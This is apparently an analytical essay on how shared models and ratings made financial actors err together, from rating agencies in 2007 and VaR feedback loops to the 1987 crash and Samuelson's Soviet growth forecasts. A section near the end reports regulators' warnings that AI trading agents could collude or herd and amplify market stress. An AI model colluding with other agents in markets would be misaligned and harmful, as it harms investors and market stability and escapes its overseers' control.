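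The agencies had little history to check their assumptions against, because large-scale lending to borrowers with poor credit, known as subprime lending, was new. In March 2007, Fitch's staff told an analyst at First Pacific Advisors, an investment firm, that their model assumed house prices would keep rising by a few percent a year, as they had for 50 years. They said the model would break down completely if prices fell by 1% or 2% a year for a long period, and that the damage might reach as high as the AA or AAA tranches. S&P's model for CDOs made of corporate debt assumed no correlation between companies in different industries.

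A second agency's opinion added little. S&P, Moody's and Fitch all offered rating software based on versions of one statistical model of joint defaults. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) examined about 30,000 tranches that banks had packaged into CDOs and found correlations between the agencies' ratings of 0.96 to 0.98. S&P and Fitch gave the same grade to 81% of the tranches that both had rated. Three accurate agencies would also have agreed, so these correlations between ratings can't be used directly in the formula for the effective number. The agreement looks bad because the ratings failed at more than one agency. S&P downgraded over 30% of structured securities in 2008 and half of them in 2009, and Moody's record was also very poor.

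The agencies also influenced what they rated. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech, 2010) describes a manual for S&P's rating software, which showed issuers when a pool had more collateral than the desired rating required, so they could remove the excess. Benmelech and Dlugosz studied around 4,000 CDO tranches backed by corporate loans and found them nearly uniform. The loans had an average rating of about B, yet more than 70% of the value of the CDOs was rated AAA. Benmelech suggests that issuers were using the agencies' models to reach the highest rating at the lowest cost. If so, any mistake in a model spread to all the deals built around it, and the deals were most likely to fail where the model was too generous.

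### The downgrades

Moody's downgraded 885 structured tranches in 2006. In 2007 and the first nine months of 2008 it downgraded 36,346, nearly a third of which had been rated AAA. The average cut was 4.7 notches in 2007 and 5.6 in 2008. Benmelech and Dlugosz compare this with ordinary corporate bonds, 30% of which Moody's downgraded in 2002 after a wave of bankruptcies, but by an average of only 1.8 notches. About 64% of the downgrades in 2007 and 2008 were of securities backed by first mortgages or home equity loans.

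The worst results came from CDOs made of other structured securities. On average, housing debt made up about 70% of their pools and tranches of other CDOs another 19%, and roughly three-quarters of the assets dated from 2005 and 2006. By February 2009 financial institutions had written down $520 billion in the crisis, including $218 billion on these CDOs. Citigroup, an American bank, lost $34.1 billion on them, the insurer AIG $33.2 billion and the Swiss bank UBS $21.9 billion. Mizuho in Japan and National Australia Bank lost money on them too.

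Some banks that had access to the same ratings as Citigroup did better. JPMorgan Chase wrote down $1.3 billion on these CDOs, and Goldman Sachs reported no write-down on them. Their better results may reflect judgement, hedging or good timing, but nobody had to buy the CDOs because of their ratings.

### Other reasons for the losses

A common explanation is that issuers paid the agencies for their ratings, which probably made the agencies less willing to look for errors. In 2006 Moody's earned 44% of its revenue from rating structured products and 32% from corporate bonds. An SEC investigation found messages in which an analyst complained that a model missed half of a deal's risk, and that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". But issuers also paid for corporate bond ratings, which held up much better. A committee of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation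 of central banks, judged in 2005 that the conflict of interest was no worse in structured finance than elsewhere. Fees can't explain why ratings of structured products did worse without another factor, such as the products' complexity or the scarcity of data on them.

Issuers could also shop for ratings by choosing whichever agency was most lenient. This can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest, because agencies' estimates of a complicated security will differ and an issuer can publish only the highest one. Since shopping depends on agencies disagreeing, it competes to some extent with the explanation that agencies made a common error because they thought alike.

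Benmelech and Dlugosz tested for shopping by asking whether tranches with one rating did worse. In the raw figures they did better:

| Agencies that rated the tranche | Tranches | Downgraded by January 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1,858 | 12.8% |
| Two | 17,927 | 16.2% |
| Three | 8,187 | 21.8% |

The home equity securities that later failed often had three ratings, which distorts a simple comparison of tranches with one rating and tranches with several. After adjusting for the type of security and its year of issue, Benmelech and Dlugosz found that tranches with a single rating were about 6 percentage points more likely to be downgraded. Tranches rated only by S&P did worst. Among AAA tranches, the difference was almost 14 points in one version of the test, but smaller and not statistically significant in another.

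So a second rating was useful. But only about 6% of the tranches had a single rating, and 86% had two or three, so this kind of ratings shopping can't explain most of the collapse. That conclusion is less certain because an issuer can get lenient ratings from both agencies it hires by threatening to drop one, which this test wouldn't detect. The test also stops in January 2008, before most of the downgrades.

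A third possibility is that investors knew the ratings were too high and used them anyway. International banking rules required only half as much capital for AAA securities as for other investment-grade ones, and AAA tranches paid more interest than AAA corporate bonds. A bank could therefore collect the extra interest while holding little capital, whatever its managers thought of the risk. In July 2007 Citigroup's chief executive, Chuck Prince, said that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance", which sounds more as if he expected trouble than as if he had been misled.

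Benmelech and Dlugosz give a reason to doubt that regulation was investors' only motive for buying AAA securities. American banks didn't yet have to apply the newest version of the international rules in mid-2008. Money market funds had to buy highly rated securities, but AA+ and AA would have qualified as well as AAA, and the three grades had almost the same historical default rates. Issuers nevertheless turned 70% to 85% of a typical deal into AAA tranches and produced few AA+ or AA ones. Buyers seem to have treated AAA as a synonym for safe, delegating their judgement to the rating agencies, which investors who were only gaming the rules would not have needed to do.

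The last rival explanation is the fall in house prices itself. Anyone who owned American mortgage debt was going to lose money, with or without ratings. Coval and colleagues add that senior tranches would have failed together even if their ratings had been right. Pooling loans removes the bad luck of individual borrowers but leaves the risk that the whole economy does badly. A senior tranche therefore defaults mostly in a deep recession, when its owner's other investments are also failing. It can still have the same rating as a corporate bond with the same chance of default, because ratings measured how much an investor could expect to lose but not the economic conditions in which the losses would come.

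Lost independence therefore explains less than the popular story claims. Reliance on ratings helps explain who lost money, but it didn't cause house prices to fall, and it doesn't explain why the agencies were too optimistic. Cautious institutions that wanted riskless assets ended up owning concentrated bets on American housing, and because all of them had accepted the same grade, they discovered the mistake together. Their reliance on ratings probably also made the total loss larger. According to Coval and colleagues, demand for highly rated tranches lowered the cost of borrowing and fed the rise in house prices. First Pacific's analyst exposed the central weakness with a few questions on the telephone. More independent buyers would still have been uncertain about subprime loans, but in different ways, and some would have refused to buy or demanded a higher return.

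Nobody has measured this share of the damage directly. That would require a comparison with similar investors who ignored ratings, and the regulations made such investors hard to find.

### What insurers did when the rules changed

In a comment to the SEC, White had urged regulators to stop delegating judgements about safety to the rating agencies and make each institution justify its own choice of bonds. Congress went some way towards this in the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, which required federal agencies to replace credit ratings in their regulations with other measures of creditworthiness. The act did not bind the states, which regulate insurance.

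Insurance regulators had already reduced their reliance on ratings. By late 2009, downgrades had raised the amount of capital life insurers had to hold. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Life Insurance Firms Seek Relief as Slumping Non-Agency MBS Push Capital Requirements* (2009) reported that the insurers held $145 billion of home-mortgage securities without a federal guarantee, and that by their own account the capital required had risen five-fold to $11 billion in six months. The NAIC stopped using ratings for these securities at the end of 2009, and for securities backed by commercial mortgages a year later. It cited doubts about the accuracy of ratings and hired two investment firms, PIMCO for home mortgages and BlackRock for commercial ones, to estimate the expected loss on each security.

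*Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry* (Becker, Opp and Saidi, 2020) explains the new calculation. Suppose PIMCO expects a security to lose 12% of its face value, and an insurer already carries it in its accounts at 90% of face value. The insurer has absorbed 10 percentage points of the loss, so its capital requirement depends on the remaining 2. After the crisis, most insurers carried their mortgage securities well below face value, and the remainder was usually close to zero. The capital therefore covered the losses that PIMCO and BlackRock expected but not unexpected losses, which capital requirements are meant to cover.

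Becker and Opp (2013), in *Regulatory reform and risk-taking*, calculated that insurers needed $3.73 billion of capital for mortgage securities in 2012, but would have needed $19.36 billion under the old system.

Under the old rules, a downgrade raised the capital requirement, which gave all the owners of a bond a reason to sell it at the same time. Becker and colleagues found that after the reform, insurers became much less likely to sell downgraded mortgage securities. Their treatment of other downgraded bonds, whose capital requirements still depended on ratings, didn't change in the same way. The speculative-grade share of insurers' mortgage securities rose from 22% in 2009 to 34% in 2015, while the share among their other bonds stayed at about 5%.

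The new system had sharp thresholds, which allow a more exact test. When the uncovered loss on a security rose from just below 2.95% to just above it, a life insurer's capital charge jumped from 1.3% to 4.6%, although the security was hardly any riskier. Life insurers were between 1.2 and 6.3 percentage points more likely to sell securities that had just crossed a threshold, so they were reacting to the rule. This is good evidence that much of insurers' common behaviour before 2009 also came from the rule attached to ratings, rather than from a shared trust in the agencies' opinions.

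Whether insurers used this freedom well is harder to judge. Hanley and Nikolova (2021), in *Rethinking the Use of Credit Ratings in Capital Regulations*, found that the change made insurers less likely to sell distressed mortgage securities, sell corporate bonds to book gains, or raise outside money. That may have prevented forced sales that would have pushed prices down further, but this benefit can't justify lower capital requirements for new securities. Hanley and Nikolova also found that insurers could now buy more low-rated mortgage securities while holding much less capital. Becker and colleagues report that life insurers did so, and that they took a larger share of new commercial mortgage securities, especially the riskier ones, when that market revived in 2012. According to Retirement Income Journal, private equity firms that acquired life insurers between 2009 and 2014 also bought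 many mortgage securities at depressed prices.

The change replaced one shared tool with another. Insurers' capital requirements had depended on the opinions of several agencies, and now they depended on one firm's model for each type of mortgage. The regulator now chose and paid the supplier, so issuers could no longer shop for the best grade. But Becker and colleagues judge the new measures "not substantially different from credit ratings", since both focus on expected losses and neglect extreme events. On average, the two firms' estimates also implied that a security was worth 86% of face value when it was trading at 81%, partly because they left out missed interest payments. An error in PIMCO's model would have affected every insurer that held home-mortgage securities, just as an error at Moody's had.

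Two insurers could now face different capital requirements for the same security, but only because they carried it at different values in their accounts, and neither had to form its own view of the security.

### How dependent insurers and regulators are now

State regulators still use ratings for most of insurers' bonds. *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims* (Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne, 2026), written for the NAIC by its staff, describes a move from "blind reliance" on ratings to "informed reliance". Any agency that the SEC recognises can currently apply to have its ratings count, and the NAIC sets no further criteria. The NAIC is developing a way to assess the agencies themselves.

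Regulators have also created a procedure for challenging individual ratings. A regulator, or an analyst at the NAIC's Securities Valuation Office, can start a challenge by finding a rating unreasonable. If an internal committee agrees, the office asks the insurers that hold the security for information and makes its own assessment. The challenge continues only if the office's grade is at least three notches from the agency's, the distance from AAA to AA−. A group of regulators then hears from the insurer, and from the rating agency if the insurer wants it there, and votes. If they vote against the rating, one from another eligible agency can replace it, and the office's own grade applies only when there isn't one.

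Sonnichsen and colleagues expect regulators to use this power rarely, in isolated and egregious cases. The rating errors of 2007 were often larger than three notches, but they were not isolated. A procedure that examines one security at a time and accepts a second agency's rating as the remedy would have been a poor defence against an assumption that all three agencies shared.

The NAIC adopted the procedure in August 2024 and then delayed its start, originally due in January 2026, according to a press release from KBRA, a smaller rating agency with an interest in the outcome. *NAIC proposal sees insurers snub debt rated by smaller agencies* reported that some insurers began to avoid debt rated by smaller agencies while the procedure was still a proposal. If that continues, a rule meant to reduce blind reliance on ratings will leave insurers relying on fewer rating agencies.

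Regulators' main worry has moved from mortgages to private credit, meaning loans that don't trade on public markets. Agencies often rate these loans privately and show the rating only to the issuer and a few chosen investors. Traders Union's *U.S. insurers face scrutiny over private credit ratings use* reports that privately rated investments make up 12% of life insurers' portfolios, and up to 36% at some firms, after a ten-fold rise in the use of private ratings since 2018. This is a secondary source, but the NAIC itself warned in June 2024 that private ratings were growing rapidly and might be inflated. Outsiders can question a public rating, as First Pacific's analyst did in 2007, but few people outside the deal will ever see a private one.

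## Do shared risk models make financial firms act alike?

Investors took credit ratings from outside agencies, but large banks also use their own models to measure the risk of what they trade every day. The banks are less independent than this might suggest, because most of them calculate the same kind of number and all have reason to sell when it rises. Unlike a newspaper that printed the false armistice, which did nothing to end the war, banks that sell because they expect prices to fall help push down the prices they are measuring.

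### Value at risk

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio is expected to exceed on only a small, chosen share of days. If a bank's one-day VaR at the 99% level is $10 million, the bank expects to lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days a year. VaR does not measure how much larger those losses could be.

The simplest way to calculate VaR uses recent prices. The bank works out the portfolio's volatility, the standard deviation of its daily returns. If returns follow a normal distribution, the 99% VaR is 2.33 times the volatility, so a $1 billion portfolio with a volatility of 0.45% has a VaR of about $10.5 million.

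J.P. Morgan published its VaR method in 1994 under the name RiskMetrics, and bank supervisors soon built VaR into their rules. *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines*, the American version of those rules from the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC, traces the change to 1996. That year the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, began to require capital against losses from changes in market prices. Banks could use their own VaR models with their supervisor's approval, but they all had to estimate the loss they had a 1% chance of exceeding over ten days and hold at least three times that amount.

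Ten-day volatility is roughly √10, or 3.16, times daily volatility. For a portfolio of 100 with a daily volatility of 0.45%, the required capital is therefore

3 × 3.16 × 2.33 × 0.45 ≈ 10

and the bank can hold assets worth ten times its capital, or equity. If volatility rises to 0.5%, the requirement rises to about 11, and the bank can hold only nine times its equity.

### How selling feeds back into prices

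A VaR calculation takes prices as given. *Analysis of bank leverage via dynamical systems and deep neural networks* (2021) points out that this ignores the effect of other institutions managing their own risk. The assumption does little harm when one small firm makes it.

Suppose a firm has assets of 100, debts of 90 and equity of 10, and keeps its assets at ten times its equity. If prices fall by 1%, its assets are worth 99. It still owes 90, so its equity is 9. Ten times 9 is 90, so the firm must sell assets worth 9 and use the money to repay debt. If measured risk has also risen, and the limit has dropped to nine times equity, the firm can keep only 81 and must sell 18, almost a fifth of its assets.

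Now suppose many firms in the same position do this at once, and the price falls by 0.05% for each 1 they sell out of their original 100. Their first sale of 9 lowers the price by another 0.45%. They lose another 0.4 of equity and must sell another 3.6, which lowers the price again. The rounds get smaller and eventually stop.

| Who reacts | Limit on assets | First sale | Total sales | Total price fall |
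|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small firm | Stays at 10 times equity | 9 | 9 | 1.0% |
| One small firm | Drops to 9 times equity | 18 | 18 | 1.0% |
| Many firms | Stays at 10 times equity | 9 | 15 | 1.7% |
| Many firms | Drops to 9 times equity | 18 | 26 | 2.3% |

The result depends heavily on how easily the market absorbs the sales. If each sale moved the price twice as much, the fall in the third row would be about 4% instead of 1.7%.

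*Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2010) uses the term "endogenous risk" for risk that comes from the actions of people in the market. The risk traders perceive affects how they trade, and their trades produce the actual risk. The market settles where perceived and actual risk match. Traders who expect volatility can therefore cause it. They may also appear to have become more risk-averse when the only change is that losses have tightened their risk limits.

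A second feedback arises because firms estimate future risk from past prices. Price swings caused by forced sales raise the next day's risk estimates, which tightens the limits further.

Banks seem to behave as the first part of the loop requires. Adrian and Shin found in *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk* that financial firms have less leverage, meaning fewer assets for each unit of equity, when their VaR is higher. This association doesn't show that their sales moved prices or that their models were alike. The loop in the example can occur even with different models, as long as the firms hold similar assets, obey similar limits and have little equity to spare.

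### Portfolio insurance and the crash of 1987

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell by 22.6%. It had lost about 34% since the start of the month, or almost $1 trillion, according to the GAO, Congress's audit office. Much of the later debate was about portfolio insurance, which the firm Leland O'Brien Rubinstein and its imitators sold to pension funds and other large investors.

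An investor who wants protection from a fall in share prices can buy a put option, the right to sell at a fixed price. Portfolio insurance imitated a put by selling as the market fell and buying back as it rose, usually in stock index futures, which are contracts on the future value of a basket of shares. The losses from selling low and buying high were supposed to be smaller than the price of a real option. Stories.Finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, a recollection by a member of the official inquiry's staff, reports that $60 billion to $90 billion of shares were insured this way when the crash came. The GAO's figures imply that the whole market was worth about $3 trillion, so the insured portfolios were only 2% to 3% of it.

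The official inquiry, known as the Brady commission, blamed much of the fall on portfolio insurers and a few mutual funds, which sold without regard to price (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988). On 19 October insurers sold futures equivalent to about $4 billion of shares, over 40% of the futures volume excluding the exchange's own floor traders. Three insurers also sold just under $2 billion of shares, nearly a tenth of the day's sales on the New York Stock Exchange. One of them, Wells Fargo, sold almost $1.1 billion from General Motors' $33 billion portfolio in thirteen blocks of two million shares each (Financial History, 2018).

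These sales were only a small fraction of what the insurers' formulas called for. Other traders could see that more selling was coming, which gave them a reason to sell first or stop buying. In this way, a method that few investors used could affect many others.

The futures regulator, the CFTC (1988), examined timed trading records and criticised the "cascade" theory, in which falling futures prices drag down share prices and so trigger more portfolio insurance sales. It argued that the theory described at most a brief realignment between the two markets, caused by a change in what investors thought shares were worth. Culp, an analyst at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, argued that the commission's proposals would make markets less stable. Wells Fargo executives maintained for decades that portfolio insurance was a scapegoat.

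The critics' best evidence is that share prices fell around the world that month, including in countries where portfolio insurance was rare. Portfolio insurance therefore can't have been the only cause. Ruder (1988), then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, took a middle position. The commission's staff thought that changes in investors' views of the economy had set off the decline and that panic selling, with few buyers, had caused the collapse in the last hour. They thought large, rapid sales by institutions had made it worse.

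That seems the most defensible reading, although we can't know how the day would have gone without the insurers. Their clients were nominally independent, and each had bought a reasonable form of protection. But the product they shared relied on finding enough buyers whenever it required a sale, and each new client made that less likely.

### The quantitative funds in August 2007

Twenty years later, a group of quantitative equity hedge funds lost money together even though they had no common supplier. Such funds use formulas to rank shares, then buy those at the top and bet against those at the bottom, so their gains and losses should depend little on the overall market. In the week of 6 August 2007, many of them had their worst losses ever while the market moved much less.

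Goldman Sachs's finance chief, David Viniar, described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Under a normal distribution, nobody should expect to see even one such day in the lifetime of the universe, so the funds' risk estimates must have left something out.

Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, thought that selling by other funds caused the losses at quantitative funds that month. They couldn't see the funds' trades, so they simulated a simple strategy that bought the previous day's losing shares and sold the winners. Without any borrowing, it lost about 6.9% over 7, 8 and 9 August and then gained 5.9% on the 10th. Real funds typically multiplied such returns by borrowing. Khandani and Lo inferred that at least one large fund or trading desk had sold its portfolio quickly, perhaps because a lender had demanded more collateral. In their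 account, these sales caused losses at every fund with similar holdings, and some of those funds then cut their own positions to limit their losses. The quick rebound supports this account, because a lasting change in the shares' value wouldn't have reversed in a day.

Khandani and Lo (2011) revised their earlier account in a second paper under the same title. They simulated portfolios based on five well-known ways of ranking shares and found that funds had been reducing such positions since July and continued until the end of the year. Transaction data suggested a brief burst of selling on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on 6 August, from the opening of trading until 1 p.m. Traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell also withdrew some of their money from 8 August. The damage may therefore have come partly from a lack of buyers, as in 1987, rather than from a single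 forced sale.

Both accounts are inferences from simulated portfolios, and neither paper identifies the seller. In both, the funds had positions in common. Quantitative funds guard their formulas closely, and their managers had good reason to think they were making independent choices. But they worked from similar data and, probably, the same published research, and many made the same trades, so having different models gave them little protection once one holder had to sell.

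Supervisors still worry about this kind of similarity. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes hedge funds using borrowed money to pursue similar strategies in several countries' government bonds. Market contacts told the Bank that sales by such funds had contributed to a rise in French borrowing costs, although the effects on other markets were limited.

### Banks' models often disagreed

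The strongest evidence against the idea that VaR gave banks a common view of risk comes from tests by bank supervisors. The Basel Committee (2013) asked 15 large international banks to calculate the risk of the same hypothetical portfolios, so any differences had to come from the banks' models or from the rules that national supervisors applied to them. For the most diversified portfolio, the capital requirement ranged from about €13 million to €34 million. A second round broadly confirmed the result and found that the differences usually grew as the positions became more complex.

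Banks shared a risk measure and a basic method but still had plenty of room for judgement. They chose different stretches of price history, weighted it differently and used different shortcuts for assets that rarely trade. We can infer less from this variation about whether they would sell at the same time, because that depends on how their risk figures move and how much spare capital each bank has.

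Suppose two banks hold the same portfolio. One bank's model requires 13 units of capital and the other's requires 34, and each bank has 40 available. If measured risk rises by 30%, the requirements become about 17 and 44. Only the second bank has to sell, and the first could even buy, so the disagreement between their models protects the market. But if each bank holds only as much capital as its own model requires, both must sell on the same day despite their different figures. The committee also warned that hypothetical portfolios show how much requirements could vary, not how much banks' actual requirements do.

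Supervisors treated the variety mainly as a problem, and they had some reason to. Capital figures are meant to let outsiders compare banks, and a bank that can choose among several plausible models has an incentive to choose the one that gives the lowest capital requirement. If that incentive explains much of the variety, the banks' models differed partly because banks wanted to hold less capital, as well as because they made independent judgements.

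In October 2013 the committee used what it had learned about the variation to propose new rules in its *Fundamental review of the trading book*. Under the final version, summarised in Management Solutions' *Minimum capital requirements for market risk*, every bank must calculate its requirement with a standard formula, even if it has approval to use its own models. The formula replaces models that fail and sets a minimum for the results of those that pass. Supervisors approve models separately for each trading desk, and the rules give banks less credit for claiming that their positions offset one another.

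It is hard to make banks' risk figures comparable while keeping their judgement diverse. A capital floor based on a standard formula makes it harder for a bank to understate its risks, but it also removes the reward for noticing that an asset is safer than the formula implies. Where the floor sets the capital requirement, banks share any error in the formula. They will tend to crowd into assets the formula treats too leniently, as they did with AAA tranches.

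One advantage of the standard formula over VaR is that the committee fixes its risk weights in advance, so they don't rise automatically when markets become volatile. Banks that use the formula may become more alike in what they regard as risky, but less likely to tighten their limits on the same day, and simultaneous tightening is what drives the loop.

### Warnings about shared AI models

In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time. He listed herding as a possible future risk, according to *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* (Commons). In November 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported a stronger warning from Hall. He said trading agents, AI systems that buy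 and sell with little human direction, could collude, make prices swing more and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers.

Others made the link to shared models explicit. In June 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that AI agents "could amplify volatility in stress" if they all responded the same way to similar prompts, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* (2026). Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), raised the same concern that autumn. By then, nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks were using generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026).

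The loop requires many actors who can sell quickly, and few AI agents in British firms could yet do so when the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed the firms. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 firms surveyed used AI. Among the 105 that answered the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed agents, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive actions such as executing trades or making payments.

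The survey also found that the three largest providers accounted for 79% of firms' cloud and computing relationships. This is good evidence that firms share a risk of breakdown but weak evidence that they share judgement, because two banks can rent the same computers and run different models on them. ECB research published in November 2026 found that firms relying on a small group of AI providers could share risks even when they used AI for different tasks. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that the research drew on surveys, evidence from banks and investment funds, and emerging research, and called for better data.

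Surveys of firms can also miss risks from their customers' use of AI agents. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) studies what might happen if millions of people take investment advice from agents built on the same few models and the agents advise them to sell at the same time. The Bank of England's committee has a related worry, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Agents could move deposits between banks so fast that banks and regulators have little time to react, even if every agent is doing what its owner wants.

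Much of the evidence about how such agents would behave comes from theory and simulation. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) derives a result much like the ceiling on the effective number of independent actors. If all the agents share a foundation model, part of their risk remains however many agents there are. Both results assume that the agents are alike, but the ECB's simulations suggest that how alike they are depends on the kind of AI. Agents built on language models were less coordinated than some that learned by trial and error, but harder to predict, according to Digital Watch's *European Central Bank examines systemic risks linked to AI-driven finance*. Laboratory tests have also examined whether language models make similar choices, but they don't show how firms with different portfolios, limits and human managers would trade.

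Similar forecasts may also be a poor guide to the danger, because two agents can agree for a while by coincidence or because both have seen the same recent events. *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (2026) proposes a way to separate this from a deeper likeness, by comparing simulated groups of agents whose forecasts overlap equally but whose internal descriptions of the market differ. Supervisors cannot see these internal descriptions in real firms. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, published *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* in 2025. According to Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025), the board listed market correlations among the risks that are hardest to monitor, partly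 for lack of data.

The Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements are jointly trying to fill the gap with simulated markets in which AI agents manage portfolios. Supervisors could also adapt the Basel Committee's exercise by giving the AI systems of many firms the same portfolio and the same bad news, then comparing what each would sell and how soon.

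## Do standard textbooks make people believe the same things?

Textbooks take years to affect what people believe, whereas shared risk limits can make banks sell on the same morning. Pupils also read textbooks before they have formed their own views. A newspaper editor could judge an agency dispatch by long experience, but a sixteen-year-old reading about inflation or the causes of a war for the first time has little to compare the book with.

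Schools can end up with the same or nearly the same textbook because publishers imitate a market leader, officials restrict schools to an approved list, or the state prescribes one book for everyone. American economics courses became alike through imitation. Russian history lessons became alike as the list of approved textbooks shrank until a single state series replaced it.

### Samuelson's textbook and the Soviet economy

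Paul Samuelson, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *Economics* in 1948. The first edition sold more than 100,000 copies, and sales peaked at 182,422 in 1967, according to *The Contestable Marketplace of Ideas* (Giraud, 2017). The book covered the economy as a whole separately from individual markets and compared rival economic systems. Competing authors followed this plan, and it became the usual one for introductory courses.

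The comparison of systems in Samuelson's 1961 edition included a forecast. It put Soviet output at about half of American output, but growing faster, and graphed where each might go. In *The fragility of a discipline when a model has monopoly status*, Levy and Peart (2006) read two dates off such graphs for when the Soviet Union would overtake the United States. The earlier date assumes the fastest Soviet growth in Samuelson's range and the slowest American growth, and the later one assumes the fastest growth for both. The table adds the 1980 dates from *Soviet Growth & American Textbooks*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution.

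| Edition | Earlier overtaking date | Later overtaking date | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 1984 | 1997 | 23 to 36 |
| 1967 | 1977 | 1995 | 10 to 28 |
| 1970 | 1988 | 2005 | 18 to 35 |
| 1980 | 2002 | 2012 | 22 to 32 |

The blog's author writes that the date always moved further into the future, but in 1967 it moved closer. Samuelson noted in that edition that American growth had been at the top of the projected range and Soviet growth perhaps at the bottom, and blamed bad weather, poor crops and a shorter working week. In 1970 he again blamed the weather and the working week, and started the graph from a new year.

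Samuelson's earlier forecasts implied that the Soviet economy, starting at half the size of the American one, would catch up in 23 years if it grew about 3 percentage points faster each year, or in 36 years if it grew about 1.9 points faster. At those rates, Soviet output would have reached between 72% and 89% of American output by 1980. Yet in 1980 Samuelson still placed the overtaking more than twenty years ahead. In the 1989 edition, Samuelson and William Nordhaus wrote that "a socialist command economy can function and even thrive". The economist Bryan Caplan recalls reading that line in his first economics course in *Why Were American Econ Textbooks So Pro-Soviet?*, published on Bet On It.

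Other textbook authors made the same mistake. Levy and Peart (2011), in *Soviet growth and American textbooks*, found that between 1960 and 1980 American textbooks overestimated Soviet growth and played down the uncertainty of the estimates. Textbook authors reported that the Soviet economy was growing faster than the American one, yet kept the ratio between the sizes of the two economies constant for two decades. Campbell McConnell, whose *Economics* was the main competitor to Samuelson's textbook, put Soviet output at half the American level in 1963 and Soviet growth at two to three times the American rate. His 1990 edition still put Soviet output at half the American level. If American output had grown by 3% a year and Soviet output by 6%, the Soviet economy would have been about 9% larger than the American one by then.

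### Imitation, theory or data

Bad data can't fully explain this. Soviet planners had reason to exaggerate. The historian Robert Conquest, whom Levy and Peart quote, described how the authorities suppressed the 1937 census and shot the officials responsible for "diminishing the population of the Soviet Union". But inflated growth figures would have raised Soviet output as a share of American output from one edition to the next, and the textbook authors kept that share the same. Any reader with two editions could have seen the contradiction. Western economists also made their own estimates. Warren Nutter studied the Soviet economy for the CIA in 1951 and 1952, as *Before NBER Warren Nutter’s Soviet Research at the CIA* describes, and then directed a large study of Soviet growth.

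Caplan suspected that left-wing bias led textbooks to overstate Soviet growth. To test this, Levy and Peart sorted five textbooks by their authors' politics and by how much the books relied on simple models. If bias were the cause, the books by the three liberals, Samuelson, Lorie Tarshis and Robert Heilbroner, should have overstated growth more than the politically neutral books by McConnell and G. L. Bach. Instead, the books by Samuelson and McConnell, which both relied on simple models, overstated it most.

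The model was the production possibility frontier, a curve that shows the most an economy can produce of one thing for each amount of another. A country that wastes nothing is on the curve. Samuelson wrote in 1948 that the Russians had been on theirs before the war because they had no unemployment. If every country is on its curve, economic systems differ only in what they choose to produce. The Soviet Union invested a larger share of its output than the United States did, so in the model it had to grow faster. The forecast therefore followed from the assumption that central planning was efficient. Tarshis and Heilbroner gave more detail about Soviet institutions and were more tentative about growth.

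Caplan wasn't convinced, because the sample contained no firmly right-wing textbook, and he expected politics to be the better predictor across all economists writing on the Soviet Union. Brad DeLong argued that the optimism was a reasonable use of the standard growth model, in which output depends on capital, labour and a country's technical and organisational competence. Caplan replied point by point in *The Solow Model and Soviet Growth Optimism*, on Bet On It. Whether or not the forecast was reasonable, both accounts trace it to a theory that many economists shared.

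Imitation is harder to rule out than Levy and Peart's comparison suggests. McGraw-Hill published both Samuelson's and McConnell's textbooks, and Giraud writes that an outsider might have taken McConnell's for a less technical version of Samuelson's. The two books that were most wrong therefore shared a theory, a publisher and a structure. Five textbooks are too few to separate these influences. The shared theory is the most likely source of the error, since it explains where the forecast came from, while imitation probably helped keep the theory in print.

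### Why rival publishers did not correct it

Lecturers choose the textbooks that students buy, and a lecturer in 1970 lost nothing if a forecast for 1988 was doubtful. Levy and Peart argue that a textbook author's real client is the profession. Economists then had only one widely used model of a planned economy, so a failed forecast would have looked like a failure of economics, and it was more comfortable to blame bad weather. Models of self-interested planners appeared only in the early 1990s. Levy and Peart presented this argument as a prediction before they had systematically studied the textbooks, and it is partly about motives, which are difficult to test.

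Competition also rewarded similarity. Samuelson and McConnell each revised their books only every three years, and Giraud thinks McGraw-Hill kept both so that it always had a recent one to sell. McGraw-Hill's editors also feared competition from Richard Lipsey's best-selling British textbook. Lipsey later regretted that, under pressure from the American market, its American version came to present theory as something close to settled truth.

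Some books lost ground for political reasons. Tarshis's textbook came out in 1947, a year before Samuelson's, and sold well until conservative campaigners attacked Tarshis as a "Keynesian-Marxist". In *Credo of a Lucky Textbook Author*, Samuelson (1997) recalled that the attacks almost killed the book, which he called very good. He thought that being eclectic and centrist had helped *Economics* survive similar attacks. The attacks on Tarshis weakened one of the few rivals that avoided the error, though they had nothing to do with forecasts of Soviet growth.

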